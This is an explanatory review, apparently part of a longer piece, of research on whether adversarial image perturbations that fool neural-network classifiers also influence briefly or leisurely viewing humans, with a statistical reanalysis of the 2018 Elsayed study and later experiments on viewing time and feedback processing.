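This is a reason to doubt that masking makes the brain more like a feedforward network. A perturbation has to change the network's final answer, which depends on the features in its deepest layers. If the brain forms comparable features only with the help of recurrent processing, then masking removes some of the resemblance that might let perturbations transfer to people. Xie and colleagues used the network to measure complexity and did not test perturbed pictures, so their result doesn't settle the question. It does show that the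 brain's processing can become more feedforward without becoming more like a feedforward network's.

The table compares the timing of these experiments with that of 2018.

| Study | Picture in view | Mask begins | Effect of the mask on easy or fully visible objects | Effect on hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaei and colleagues | 34 ms | 51 ms | no significant loss | loss |
| Maniquet and colleagues | 50 ms | 50 ms | no significant loss | loss |
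| Xie and colleagues | 17 ms | 34 ms | loss | not tested |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 ms | 63 or 71 ms | no unmasked trials | no unmasked trials |

### Whether masking spares the first pass

All of this work assumes that a mask does not disrupt the first pass, but not all vision scientists agree. Rajaei and colleagues describe an older account by Breitmeyer and Ganz in which masking involves no feedback. In this account, the mask's signals in a fast visual channel catch up with the picture's signals in a slower one and disrupt them on their way up. A third account attributes the interference to cells that inhibit their neighbours within each visual area.

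Rajaei and colleagues argue against the two-channel account because their mask did not impair recognition of fully visible objects, as it should have if it disrupted the first pass. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of a significant effect, and Xie and colleagues weaken it by showing that masking did impair recognition of visible objects. They acknowledge that the link between masking and recurrent processing is open to doubt, although they think most of the evidence supports it. If the two-channel account is right, the mask in the 2018 experiment disrupted the participants' first pass instead of only removing feedback.

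Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that masking experiments don't prove that recognising a covered object requires recurrent processing. The experiments strongly suggest that it requires some kind of processing spread out over time, but a long chain of feedforward steps would also take time.

Kang and colleagues trained 23 networks to recognise overlapping items of clothing. The recurrent networks beat feedforward ones with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Performance depended mainly on how many steps of calculation a network performed in sequence, and much less on whether those steps came from extra layers or from running the same layers again. Maniquet and colleagues likewise found that a network's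 size predicted its accuracy, and that recurrent connections made no significant difference after controlling for size.

The networks used in 2018 had dozens of layers, and one had 152. Rajaei and colleagues rewrote a 152-layer ResNet as a five-layer network with recurrent connections. The 2018 ensemble was feedforward, but it may have been closer in number of processing steps to a brain that has had time to use its recurrent connections than to one that has made a single pass. Limiting viewing time would then make the brain more like the networks in wiring but less like them in amount of processing. Nobody knows which effect matters more for the transfer of perturbations from networks to people.

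### Whether 63 milliseconds is short enough

Even if masking can interrupt feedback, the mask has to appear early enough to do so. The most direct challenge to the timing used in the 2018 experiment comes from Li Zhaoping's work on visual illusions.

The theory behind it starts from Zhaoping's (2025) estimate, in *Vision*, that a person can recognise about 40 bits per second, enough for a short sentence, out of roughly a megabyte per second that the eyes send to the brain. Zhaoping proposes that most of the loss begins where signals leave V1. Later areas have to infer the scene from what remains, and then send feedback to V1 to retrieve the details that would decide between possible interpretations. This feedback mainly serves the centre of the visual field.

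An illusion made of dots can test Zhaoping's theory. A black dot and a white dot sit close together on a grey background, so that the line between them leans clockwise. Some cells in V1 respond to a light strip beside a dark strip, and the two dots fall on these strips in a way that excites cells tuned to the opposite lean. People see such a pair leaning the wrong way out of the corner of the eye, but see it correctly when they look straight at it. According to the theory, this is because feedback has checked the first guess and rejected it. A mask that comes early enough to stop the checking should make the illusion appear in the centre of vision too.

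Zhaoping tested this in 2026 with 15 people who had practised on pairs of same-coloured dots, which cause no illusion. They saw a round field of just over 100 pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds, then a mask, and reported which way most pairs leaned. When black-and-white pairs were shown for 10 milliseconds, they were right significantly less than half the time. Merely making the dots harder to see could not have taken accuracy below half. Accuracy was close to chance at 20 milliseconds, slightly above it at 30, and nearly perfect at 100.

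To separate the contributions, Zhaoping split S into a part from the first pass and a part from feedback, and fitted both to the results. For a black-and-white pair in view for t milliseconds, the parts are

S from the first pass = −0.484 × (1 − e^(−t/16.6))

S from feedback = 5.97 × (1 − e^(−(t/90.2)²)),

where the feedback part switches on only once t has passed about 17 milliseconds. The minus sign in the first line is the illusion. The table shows the values that these equations give, including one for 63 milliseconds, a duration Zhaoping did not test.

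| Time in view | S from the first pass | S from feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | −0.22 | 0.00 | 45% |
| 20 ms | −0.34 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 30 ms | −0.40 | 0.63 | 55% |
| 63 ms | −0.47 | 2.30 | 86% |
| 100 ms | −0.48 | 4.22 | 98% |

Feedback becomes stronger than the first pass somewhere between 20 and 30 milliseconds, and is nearly five times as strong at 63 milliseconds. For pairs of the same colour, where the first guess is already right and only needs confirming, feedback grows much faster (the fitted value is 35.4 instead of 90.2) and is almost complete by 63 milliseconds. If vision worked like this for photographs, participants in the 2018 experiment would have had a good deal of feedback to help them.

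Zhaoping's figures also suggest another explanation for why the mask did not harm recognition of fully visible objects in Rajaei and colleagues' experiments on covered objects. Rajaei and colleagues took this as a sign that fully visible objects need no feedback. But by Zhaoping's figures, feedback that only confirms a first guess would be largely finished when their mask began at 51 milliseconds, so the mask would do no harm even if people had used feedback. Xie and colleagues' mask began at 34 milliseconds, when this feedback would be only about half finished, and people did get worse. The timing fits this explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

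It is unclear how far the results on dots carry over to photographs of cats and dogs. Both experiments asked for one of two answers after a masked view, and the images were similar in size, with the field of dots about 13 degrees across and the photographs about 14. But the 15 observers in the dot experiment had qualified through practice sessions that six others failed, and judging the lean of a pair of dots is much simpler than recognising an animal. Zhaoping expects the fitted values to depend on the stimulus and the task. In a similar experiment, masking also brought an illusion of depth into central vision, but that illusion was built from the same kind of mismatched dots.

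The split between first pass and feedback also comes from a model fitted to people's answers, not from recordings of brain activity. Zhaoping compared it with a model that had only a feedforward part, which fitted the results much worse. But the feedforward model could not produce accuracy below 50 per cent, so it was bound to fail on the illusion. A feedforward model with a fast, misleading signal and a slower, correct one might have done better, and what the table attributes to feedback could then be a late part of the first pass. The results show convincingly that an early error gives way to a later correction, but they are weaker evidence about which connections carry that correction.

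Read this way, they leave part of the rationale for the 2018 design intact. At 63 milliseconds the correcting part has reached only 39 per cent of its full strength for black-and-white pairs, so a mask then would interrupt a correction that was well under way but far from complete. Zhaoping suggests that a mask at around 50 milliseconds does serious harm when the first guess conflicts with the answer people would eventually reach, but little harm when the two agree. They presumably agree for a clean photograph of a cat. For a cat perturbed towards dog, they conflict only if the brain's first pass makes something like the networks' mistake, and the experiment did not measure the first pass on its own.

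## How large the shift was

The experiment recorded which button each person pressed and how quickly. The perturbations swayed people's answers, but it takes some work to find out by how much. Elsayed and colleagues published their main results as a chart, with stars for statistical significance and no numbers for the heights of the bars. The team posted the individual answers on the Open Science Framework, an online repository, to accompany the 2023 paper. Apart from those answers, the only sources for the size of the effect are a table that counts participants and one line of statistics that the team published five years after the experiment.

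### The people and their trials

Thirty-eight people with normal or corrected sight took part. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, all of them came from the researchers' own institute, though none worked on projects with the team, and nobody recorded their age or sex. As colleagues of people who build image classifiers, they may have known what an adversarial picture is. They could hardly have used that knowledge in a sixteenth of a second, but they weren't a representative sample of the public.

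The conference version of the paper, unlike the early version, mentions practice. Each session began with one or more demo trials, in which the picture stayed up for a long time and people were told whether they had answered correctly. Labels beside the buttons showed which answer each one stood for.

Of the 38 participants, 35 did sessions with cats and dogs, 24 with spiders and snakes, and 32 with broccoli and cabbage. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. The team did not calculate in advance how many people it would need.

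### The pull towards the target

In the false condition, where neither answer was right, people chose the target more than half the time in all three groups, and each result was statistically significant. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues report that the difference between the groups was also significant (p below 0.05).

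With many trials, even a small shift can be statistically significant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 35 people each answered 100 false trials. Chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.8 percentage points, so target rates of 52 and 60 per cent would both be significantly above 50, although 60 per cent would be a much larger effect. If the pattern determined one answer in ten and people guessed on the rest, they would choose the target 55 per cent of the time, rising to 60 per cent if it determined one in five.

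### Extra mistakes when the right answer was available

People were also significantly less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. They were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than upside down, which is a more telling comparison because it controls for the amount of added pattern. For this comparison, Elsayed and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for pets and vegetables and of 0.05 for spiders and snakes.

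A supplementary table shows how many participants followed the trend. These counts allow a simple check called a sign test. If turning the pattern upside down made no difference, each person would be as likely to do worse with one version as with the other, like a coin toss. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the pattern the right way up. The chance of at least 22 heads in 35 tosses is

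Σ C(35, k) ÷ 2³⁵, for k from 22 to 35, which is 0.088,

where C(35, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.18. The table gives the doubled figure for every comparison.

| Group | People | Less accurate on perturbed than clean | p | Less accurate on perturbed than flipped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 0.0001 | 22 | 0.18 |
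| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 0.007 | 16 | 0.15 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 0.11 | 23 | 0.02 |

Only the vegetable group passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in the comparison with flipped pictures. For pets, a p-value below 0.001 in the paper becomes 0.18.

But the sign test ignores the size of each person's difference, so someone who did 20 points worse counts the same as someone who did 1 point worse. It also can't show that the 13 people who went against the trend on pets were immune. A participant with 140 trials on one pair of categories, a quarter of them in each condition, would see 35 perturbed and 35 flipped pictures. At about 75 per cent accuracy, the difference between the two scores would typically be off by 10 points through luck. Even if the perturbation lowered this person's accuracy by 6 points, the scores would come out in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

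With cats and dogs, 29 people did worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, but only 22 did worse on them than on flipped ones. This suggests that the flipped pattern also reduced people's accuracy, so a good part of the drop from clean to perturbed pets may be due to ordinary image degradation. With vegetables the counts are 21 and 23, so the flipped pattern may have hardly affected people's accuracy. For most of the networks, however, flipped perturbations reduced accuracy more on vegetables than on any other group.

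Spiders and snakes showed the strongest pull in the false condition but have the highest p-value here. This is partly because fewer people did these sessions. With 35 people instead of 24, and the same average gap and number of trials per person, a p-value of 0.05 would have fallen to about 0.02, still well above 0.001. If the pull measured in the false condition caused the extra mistakes, groups with more pull should show more extra mistakes. The mismatch could be chance, and p-values are a poor guide to size (the share of people who did worse than on flipped pictures was slightly higher for spiders and snakes than for pets). But the mismatch would also be expected if some of the mistakes came from covered details, and not only from a push towards the other category.

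### Why pooled trials look more certain than they are

Besides the sign test's insensitivity, pooling trials probably helps explain the gap between 0.001 and 0.18. Elsayed and colleagues describe the comparison with flipped pictures as an average "across all trials", but the caption of their chart refers to an average across all subjects. If they did pool everyone's trials, the test would have treated a thousand answers from two people the same as one answer each from a thousand people.

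Suppose N people each see k perturbed and k flipped pictures and get a share a of them right. Suppose also that people really differ in how much the perturbation affects them, with a typical spread of s around the average. The standard error of the average gap then follows from

standard error² = s² ÷ N + 2a(1 − a) ÷ (N × k).

The first term is chance variation in who took part, which only more participants can reduce. The second is chance variation on individual trials, which shrinks as each person does more trials. Pooling the trials leaves out the first term.

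Pooling everyone's trials can make the shift look much more certain than it is. Suppose, using made-up but reasonable values, that 35 people each see 80 pictures of each kind and get about 75 per cent right, with an average gap of 4 points between the two kinds. Pooling gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a p-value of about 0.0005. If people's true gaps typically lie 8 points above or below the average, the standard error is really 1.8 points and the p-value about 0.03. Pooling also gives the most weight to whoever did the most trials.

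A pooled test shows fairly well whether the direction of the pattern mattered to these people looking at these pictures, but it overstates how sure anyone can be that the result would hold for other people or other pictures. In the examples that Elsayed and colleagues showed in their talk, only four to seven people had seen each version of a picture under the brief display, too few to tell which pictures had an effect. All the participants also saw photographs from the same collection, so if those photographs were unusually easy to perturb, testing more people would not reveal it.

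None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked how large the effects were or how the tests dealt with repeated trials. One of them called the experiments well designed but said that psychophysics, the measurement of how people respond to stimuli, was outside their field.

### The 2023 figures for the same data

Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 answers, treating each person's result on each pair of categories as one data point, which avoids most of the pooling problem. Across the three groups, people made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points, with t(91) = 4.463 and Cohen's d = 0.66.

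The paper's text doesn't give the average difference, but the other figures are enough to estimate it closely. The t value is the average divided by its standard error, and the confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. An average of roughly 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4, fits all the reported figures. That is about one extra mistake in every sixteen pictures, and it is the best single measure of how much the perturbations changed people's answers when a right answer was available.

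The effect size is harder to accept as it stands. Cohen's d expresses a difference as a multiple of the spread in the data, and there are two ways to calculate it from t when each condition has n entries:

- each entry compared with itself: d = t ÷ √n = 4.463 ÷ √91 = 0.47
- two separate sets of people: d = t × √(2 ÷ n) = 4.463 × √(2 ÷ 91) = 0.66

The printed effect size, d, matches the formula for separate groups of people, but in this experiment the same people saw both kinds of picture. The degrees of freedom (the number in brackets after t) don't show which test the team ran, because they should be 90 for a within-person comparison or 180 for separate groups, and the paper gives 91. For the untimed cat-and-dog test in the same paper, however, the team reports a t of 3.19 with 50 people and a d of 0.45, which matches the within-person formula.

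The participant counts from 2018 also support a within-person d of 0.47. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that value means about 68 per cent of entries should show more errors with the pattern the right way up, while a d of 0.66 would predict about 75 per cent. The total across the three groups was 61 of 91, or 67 per cent. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.66 matters to anyone comparing this study with others or using it to plan a new one, though it does not affect the 6.4-point figure.

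The 91 entries come from only 38 people. If someone who is easily swayed on cats is also easily swayed on cabbages, that person's second and third entries add less information than the first. At worst, if each person's gap is identical for every pair of categories, the 91 entries count as no more than about 38. Then t falls to 2.9 (p < 0.01), and the interval widens from 4–9 points to about 2–11. The real situation must be better than that, because part of each person's gap is trial-by-trial luck that doesn't carry over between sessions. The effect is therefore statistically significant even in the worst case, but its size could be anything from barely noticeable to fairly substantial.

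*Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) amended the credits for one illustration and added three references to the 2023 paper. It left the statistics unchanged, including the value of 0.66.

The 2018 and 2023 papers report the effect from the same data set, since the later paper added no new participants to the original experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran brief, masked versions of their later experiments. These used weaker perturbations and had people compare two altered copies of a photograph, so they are related evidence but not a direct repeat of the 2018 task.

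### Quick answers and slow ones

The button box also timed each answer from the moment the picture appeared. In the false condition, people were quickest with spiders and snakes, slower with cats and dogs, and slowest with broccoli and cabbage. They answered faster in the groups where the perturbation swayed their choices more. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between response time and the size of this effect (p < 0.01), and suggest that people answered more confidently when the perturbation worked better.

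A correlation of −1 means that the points lie on a perfectly straight downward line. The correlation here is based on three points, one for each pair of categories. Three unrelated pairs of numbers will fall in opposite order one time in six. If the numbers come from bell curves, their correlation will be stronger than 0.95, in either direction, about one time in five. The reported p-value reflects how nearly straight the line was, but some of that straightness must be luck, because each point is an average with a margin of error, and even a perfect underlying relation should have produced some scatter. The order could also arise because broccoli and cabbage are harder to tell apart than a spider and a snake, whether or not the pictures are altered.

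The evidence within each group is better because the two possible answers stay the same. Elsayed and colleagues split each group's false trials into thirds by response time. People chose the target significantly more than half the time when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Four p-values in their talk slides miss significance or only just reach it (0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31). There are nine thirds in all, so these are presumably for the three slow thirds and one of the middle ones.

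That doesn't establish that the images had no effect on slow answers. With only a third of the trials, each group of answers has a margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as the whole set. Suppose the effect were 6 points in the quick third and 3 points in the slow third, each with a standard error of 2. The quick result would be clearly significant and the slow one wouldn't, but the difference between them would be 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which isn't significant either. The researchers report no direct test of quick against slow answers. Quick answers showed a clear effect in every group, which makes the pattern more believable, but how much weaker the effect was in slow answers remains uncertain.

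If the pattern is real, it has several possible explanations. People who answered slowly did not see the picture for longer, since the mask had already replaced it. They may have seen too little to form an opinion, hesitated and guessed, which would bring the rate towards 50 per cent. This is close to the researchers' own idea about confidence. Or quick answers may have relied more on the brain's first impression, and slower ones on later processing that partly corrected it, which would fit the theory behind the short display fairly well. The timings can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a third, that some people are both quicker and easier to sway than others.

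When a right answer was available, the relation seems to reverse. All three groups took longer over the perturbed pictures than over the clean or flipped ones. Only two of the comparisons were significant, but if the pattern had no effect on speed, the perturbed pictures would be slowest in all three groups only one time in 27. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to contradict the result from the false condition. They suggest that people slow down because the real cat competes with the added dog-like features, a conflict absent from the false condition. People would also slow down if the pattern covered details of the picture, so the response times don't help establish how many of the extra mistakes came from a push towards the target.

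### People beside networks

The two networks kept for testing classified 96 to 100 per cent of clean pictures correctly, but only 6 to 17 per cent of perturbed ones. The figure for people compares perturbed pictures with flipped ones. On that comparison, the networks' accuracy fell by between 72 and 89 percentage points, depending on the network and the pair of categories, while people's fell by about 6.4 points. The networks' loss was eleven to fourteen times as large.

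Percentage points can mislead when the starting points differ, and people started with lower accuracy because they only glimpsed the pictures. S, the measure used above for the strength of evidence for the right answer in two-way choices, allows for this. If people were right on 75 per cent of flipped pictures (a made-up figure), a loss of 6.4 points lowers their S by about 0.3. The networks' S falls by between 3.6 and 5.7, roughly 11 to 18 times as much. If people were right on 90 per cent of flipped pictures, the networks' drop is 6 to 10 times as large as theirs. In both cases, the gap is far too wide to be explained by the difficulty of the task.

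Part of the gap between the accuracy the networks lost and the accuracy people lost comes from the choice of networks, since a design less like those in the ensemble would probably have lost less. People also sometimes see so little in 63 milliseconds that neither the photograph nor the perturbation can guide them. If that happened on half the trials, which is surely an overestimate, their accuracy on the other half would have fallen by about 13 points, still much less than the networks' accuracy fell.

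In the talk, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people are much more robust than machine-learning models even when they have little time. The data clearly support this. They don't fully support another conclusion on the same slides, that the "decision boundary of our visual system seems to be consistent with" an ensemble of convolutional networks. A decision boundary is the dividing line between, for example, the pictures someone would call a cat and those they would call a dog. The attack moved every one of these pictures across the networks' boundary. If people's boundary were in the same place, they would have called most of the perturbed cats dogs. Instead, they made one extra mistake in sixteen, which suggests that the perturbations moved pictures in roughly the right direction for people too, but usually not far enough to change the answer.

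The 2023 experiments allow a fairer comparison because the network was given the same two-way choice as the people. When no pixel value could change by more than 2 levels, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's choices agreed with the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials in one experiment. The choices of a network that was not used to compute the perturbations agreed on 85.3 per cent. The network exceeded the 50 per cent expected from guessing by about 18 times as much as people did. This ratio is slightly above the range for 2018, though the perturbations were sixteen times weaker and people could look for as long as they liked.

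People are much harder to sway than networks, and Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a small part of the difference to inattention, since anyone who isn't looking will average 50 per cent. They expect the larger causes to be differences in how people and networks learn and what they use vision for. Even millions of photographs provide less experience than growing up in the world, and other researchers have found that networks trained on more pictures resist attacks better. People also use their eyes for much more than naming objects, and networks trained on several tasks at once are harder to mislead on each of them. Typical classifiers represent depth and the boundaries between objects implicitly at best, and representing them explicitly also seems to help.

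The remaining difference they list is the wiring. The visual cortex has many recurrent connections, and several recent networks with such connections have proved more robust than purely feedforward ones.

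## What happened when people had more time

Everyone in the 2018 experiment saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, so its evidence on longer viewing comes mainly from one photograph of a spider. The researchers had altered it to make neural networks classify it as a snake. Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake. After the experiment, 13 participants judged the same picture in an email survey with no time limit, and none called it a snake. Elsayed and colleagues wrote on one slide of their talk that long viewing reduces the effect's transfer from networks to people, and on a later slide that transfer "mostly vanishes".

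### What one spider can show

The difference between four in six and none in 13 is probably not due to chance. If viewing time made no difference, all four "snake" answers would fall among the six hurried viewers only about one time in 260. But the team picked this spider as an example because hurried viewers often got it wrong, so their 67 per cent error rate is likely an overestimate.

The larger problem is that people with more time would also recognise a clean photograph of a spider. To show that the perturbation lost its effect, the researchers needed to compare perturbed and clean versions at both viewing times. In the brief display, one of four people called the clean photograph a snake, compared with four of six for the perturbed one. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so it isn't certain that this perturbation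 had an effect even in the brief display.

Thirteen people are also too few to show that no effect remained. On average, the 2018 perturbations caused about one extra mistake in every 16 pictures. If the perturbed spider still misled one in 16 people who had more time to look, there would be a 43 per cent chance that all 13 would answer "spider".

Beyond the spider, the team had the impression that the right answer stayed obvious in most of the pictures when people looked longer, and invited readers to check this on the printed examples. Most readers will probably agree. But a picture that is obviously of a cat can still look slightly like a dog, and nobody can measure that by asking what the picture shows.

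Elsayed and colleagues nevertheless suggested that sideways and feedback connections help to protect people who have time. Even a large, careful version of the email survey could not have shown that those connections were responsible. Respondents saw no mask, could look directly at each leg in turn, and could stop and reason about what they saw. Any of these might have helped. The early version of the paper mentions "higher level cognitive mechanisms" alongside feedback.

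The team also offered an alternative explanation, in which feedback doesn't protect people. People with unlimited time may be highly vulnerable to perturbations that a purely feedforward network can't produce because its wiring differs too much from a brain's. A network with feedback might then produce images that mislead people however long they look. The spider fits both explanations equally well.

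Defining a right answer is also a problem, because the standard was the judgement of people with plenty of time. If most of the 13 had answered "snake", the perturbation might have fooled them or it might have turned the picture into one of a snake, and that standard could not distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of right answers than human labels.

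### From "human" to "time-limited humans"

The paper's February 2018 title, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, did not mention a time limit. By May, the second half had become *Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. A NeurIPS reviewer called the time limit a strong assumption and found the result less useful in practice because of it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2019) titled their *Journal of Vision* item *Adversarial examples influence human visual perception*. This title again omits the time limit, but it replaces "fool" with "influence", which better describes an effect of one picture in sixteen.

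The press reported on the February version. Gizmodo's *Image Manipulation Hack Fools Humans and Machines* opens by describing a hack that also works on people, and gives the viewing time of 60 to 70 milliseconds only well into the article. Its one example of a result is the dog that people called a cat "100 percent of the time", but it doesn't mention that this figure came from seven people. It then suggests that politicians might adjust their faces in television advertisements, which viewers watch for much longer than 70 milliseconds. The Next Web (2018) was more careful about viewing time and told readers that the picture of a cat altered to look like a dog probably passes for a dog at a glance.

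### Cat or dog, with no time limit

Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. Fifty people recruited online chose the wrong animal on 13.5 per cent of pictures with the perturbation the right way up and on 8.9 per cent with it upside down. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.7 to 7.5 points implied by the reported t of 3.19. The two error rates should have been about equal if having more time had removed the effect.

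It is unclear whether the effect shrank when people had more time. The difference in the brief task was about 6.4 points, with an interval of 4 to 9, so the two results overlap widely. The published effect sizes suggest a drop, from a Cohen's d of 0.66 to 0.45, but the within-person figure for the brief task is 0.47. The closeness of that figure to 0.45 is weak evidence that the effect stayed the same, because d also depends on how many trials each person did.

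The evidence measure S gives a fairer comparison of the two tasks than percentage points do. Without a time limit, errors rose from 8.9 to 13.5 per cent, a fall in S of about 0.47. In the brief task, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, which is a fall in S of about 0.3 if people were right on 75 per cent of the flipped pictures, or about 0.57 if they were right on 90 per cent. These figures show no sign that extra time made people much harder to sway.

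The comparison is rough, though. The 38 people in the brief task were colleagues of the researchers and did it in a controlled setting, while the 50 in the later task used their own computers. The figure for the brief task also averages over three pairs of categories, and the later one covers only cats and dogs. The online participants had no time limit, but they could still click after half a second, and their error rate of 8.9 per cent on cats and dogs with the pattern upside down suggests that some of them hurried or weren't paying attention.

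Veerabadran and colleagues took the extra errors as a sign that covered detail may explain part of the 2018 effect. The concern is reasonable, because a longer look can correct a hasty impression but can't restore a whisker that the pattern has hidden. The same numbers would also appear if the pattern made cats look slightly more like dogs at any viewing time. Under both explanations, the perturbations caused extra mistakes even without a short display. The team would have needed an untimed version of the false condition to tell the two explanations apart.

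### Comparing two copies at leisure

The main experiments of 2023 came close to that. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no mask, and the images stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key. They answered a question shown above the images, such as "Which image looks more cat-like?"

A short display had been necessary in 2018 partly because a clearly visible cat leaves people almost no room for error. In the paired task the original object is equally visible in both copies, so it can't guide the choice. Suppose that evidence simply adds up. Let v be how cat-like the original photograph is, a how much one perturbation adds to that, and b how much the other adds. The evidence for choosing the first copy is then

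S = (v + a) − (v + b) = a − b.

The original photograph cancels out of the comparison, however long people look at it. If the perturbations have no effect, S is zero and people choose each copy half the time. Accuracy is also most sensitive to small changes in S at this point. A shift in S of 0.08 moves choices from 50 to 52 per cent, a difference that is twice its standard error after about 2,500 trials. For someone naming a single picture with 99 per cent accuracy, the same shift would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 120,000 trials in each condition.

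Veerabadran and colleagues ran three versions of the task, each with 389 to 396 people. The table gives the size of the lean, averaged over four values of ε from 2 to 16.

| The two copies | Lean above 50% (95% interval) | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points | One copy may just be sharper |
| A photograph of something else perturbed towards cat, and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | The first copy looks more distorted |
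| An omelette perturbed towards cat, and the same omelette perturbed towards truck | 5 to 7 points | Little, though people may take an odd question in different ways |

People's preference for the copy that the networks predicted grew with ε, but it was present even at ε = 2, where the perturbed copies look virtually identical. In the omelette version, people chose that copy on about 52 per cent of trials at this level. Such a small effect would be hard to detect in one person, who saw only about 24 pairs at each level, so the evidence comes from combining the results of nearly 400 people. Each session also included eight pairs with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered cat beside an unaltered dog, and the program ended the session of anyone who got one of these wrong (two in the omelette version). The participants were therefore more reliably attentive than people online generally are.

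Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the seven researchers from 2018, tried the task on the audience of the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, using a pair of images at an ε of 2. Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50 per cent more hands went up for the copy perturbed towards cat, which would be a 60 to 40 split. That is far larger than the measured effect, but the audience judged only one pair and could see each other's hands.

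With unlimited time, participants could have looked back and forth between the copies, found a faint curve in one and decided it looked like a tail. The lean would then result from deliberate searching and be weak evidence about ordinary seeing. Two findings make this less likely. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no good evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture across a plain sky, swayed people more than inconspicuous ones. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did weakly predict which pictures swayed people most (the rank correlations were between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

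These results show that the effect can be measured without a short display. A short display is one way to stop the original object from determining every answer, but having people compare two copies works better, with perturbations as little as a sixteenth as strong. The results also count against a strong version of the feedback theory, in which feedback completely removes the perturbations' influence. People who could look as long as they wanted, with every connection in the visual system available, were still biased in the same direction as the networks.

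More time may still weaken the effect. The team also ran brief, masked versions of the paired experiments, which could show how much, but the main text of the paper doesn't compare the two sets of results. Leaning towards one copy is also a much smaller effect than misidentifying the picture. Nobody in these experiments mistook an omelette for a cat, and people made relatively few errors when naming single pictures, even with ε at 16. The results therefore support the 2018 claim that people with time mostly name the picture correctly, but contradict the claim that the perturbations stop affecting them.

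### Perturbations that work from 17 to 800 milliseconds

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo got much larger effects without any mask. People recruited online saw one picture for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in 2018, and then picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to generate the perturbations. With the largest perturbations they counted as small, about 90 per cent of people's answers did not match the original category. When the researchers aimed a perturbation at a particular category, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing.

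The size of these perturbations is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The limit was 30, which is equivalent to changing each of the 150,528 pixel values by about 20 levels. So these pictures swayed people far more than the 2018 pictures did, although the changes were probably no larger overall.

The team then varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds, using perturbations of size 20, or about 13 levels per pixel value. According to Gaziv and colleagues' supplement, people abandoned the original category at a largely stable rate across these times, and shorter displays raised the rate modestly or not at all.

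Online participants don't attend to every trial, so the team corrected each person's scores. If someone picks at random among N options on a share γ of trials, and the measured rate of some answer is p̂, the rate when the person is paying attention is

p = (p̂ − γ ÷ N) ÷ (1 − γ).

The researchers used trials with an obvious answer to estimate γ, the share of trials on which inattentive participants guessed at random. It averaged 4.9 per cent and was zero for at least half of the participants. With nine options, correcting for a γ of 5 per cent raises a measured rate of 60 per cent to only 62.6 per cent, so inattention can hardly have produced or hidden the main result.

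The longest viewing times matter most for the feedback theory, because 800 milliseconds is long enough for both fast and slow feedback, and for eye movements. The pictures were only about 6 degrees across, so most of each one fell on or near the fovea even if people didn't move their eyes. If feedback protected people from perturbations in general, the effect should have faded as viewing time increased, but it largely didn't.

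The results for short flashes are less informative because, without a mask, even a 17-millisecond flash can leave the brain time for feedback. Masks could therefore still have a large effect even if the line is flat from 17 to 200 milliseconds.

Another objection is that these pictures differ in kind from those of 2018. When nine people in ten no longer report the original animal, perhaps too little of it is left for feedback to recover, and the picture now shows something else. In 2018 the cat usually remained recognisable, so enough was left for feedback to use. The viewing-time test did include perturbations from an ordinary network, which are closer to those of 2018, but they barely affect people in the nine-way task. With a single network and no direct comparison of copies, a shift of a few points would be easy to miss.

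The result bears even more directly on the 2018 team's alternative, that people with more time are vulnerable but not to perturbations made with feedforward networks. Gaziv and colleagues used 50-layer ResNets, which are feedforward like the networks in the 2018 ensemble, and their perturbations did affect people who had 800 milliseconds to look. These ResNets differed from the ordinary version of the same network in how they were trained. So people with more time do seem to be vulnerable, but the explanation based on feedforward networks seems wrong, because a network doesn't need feedback connections to produce perturbations that work during a longer look.

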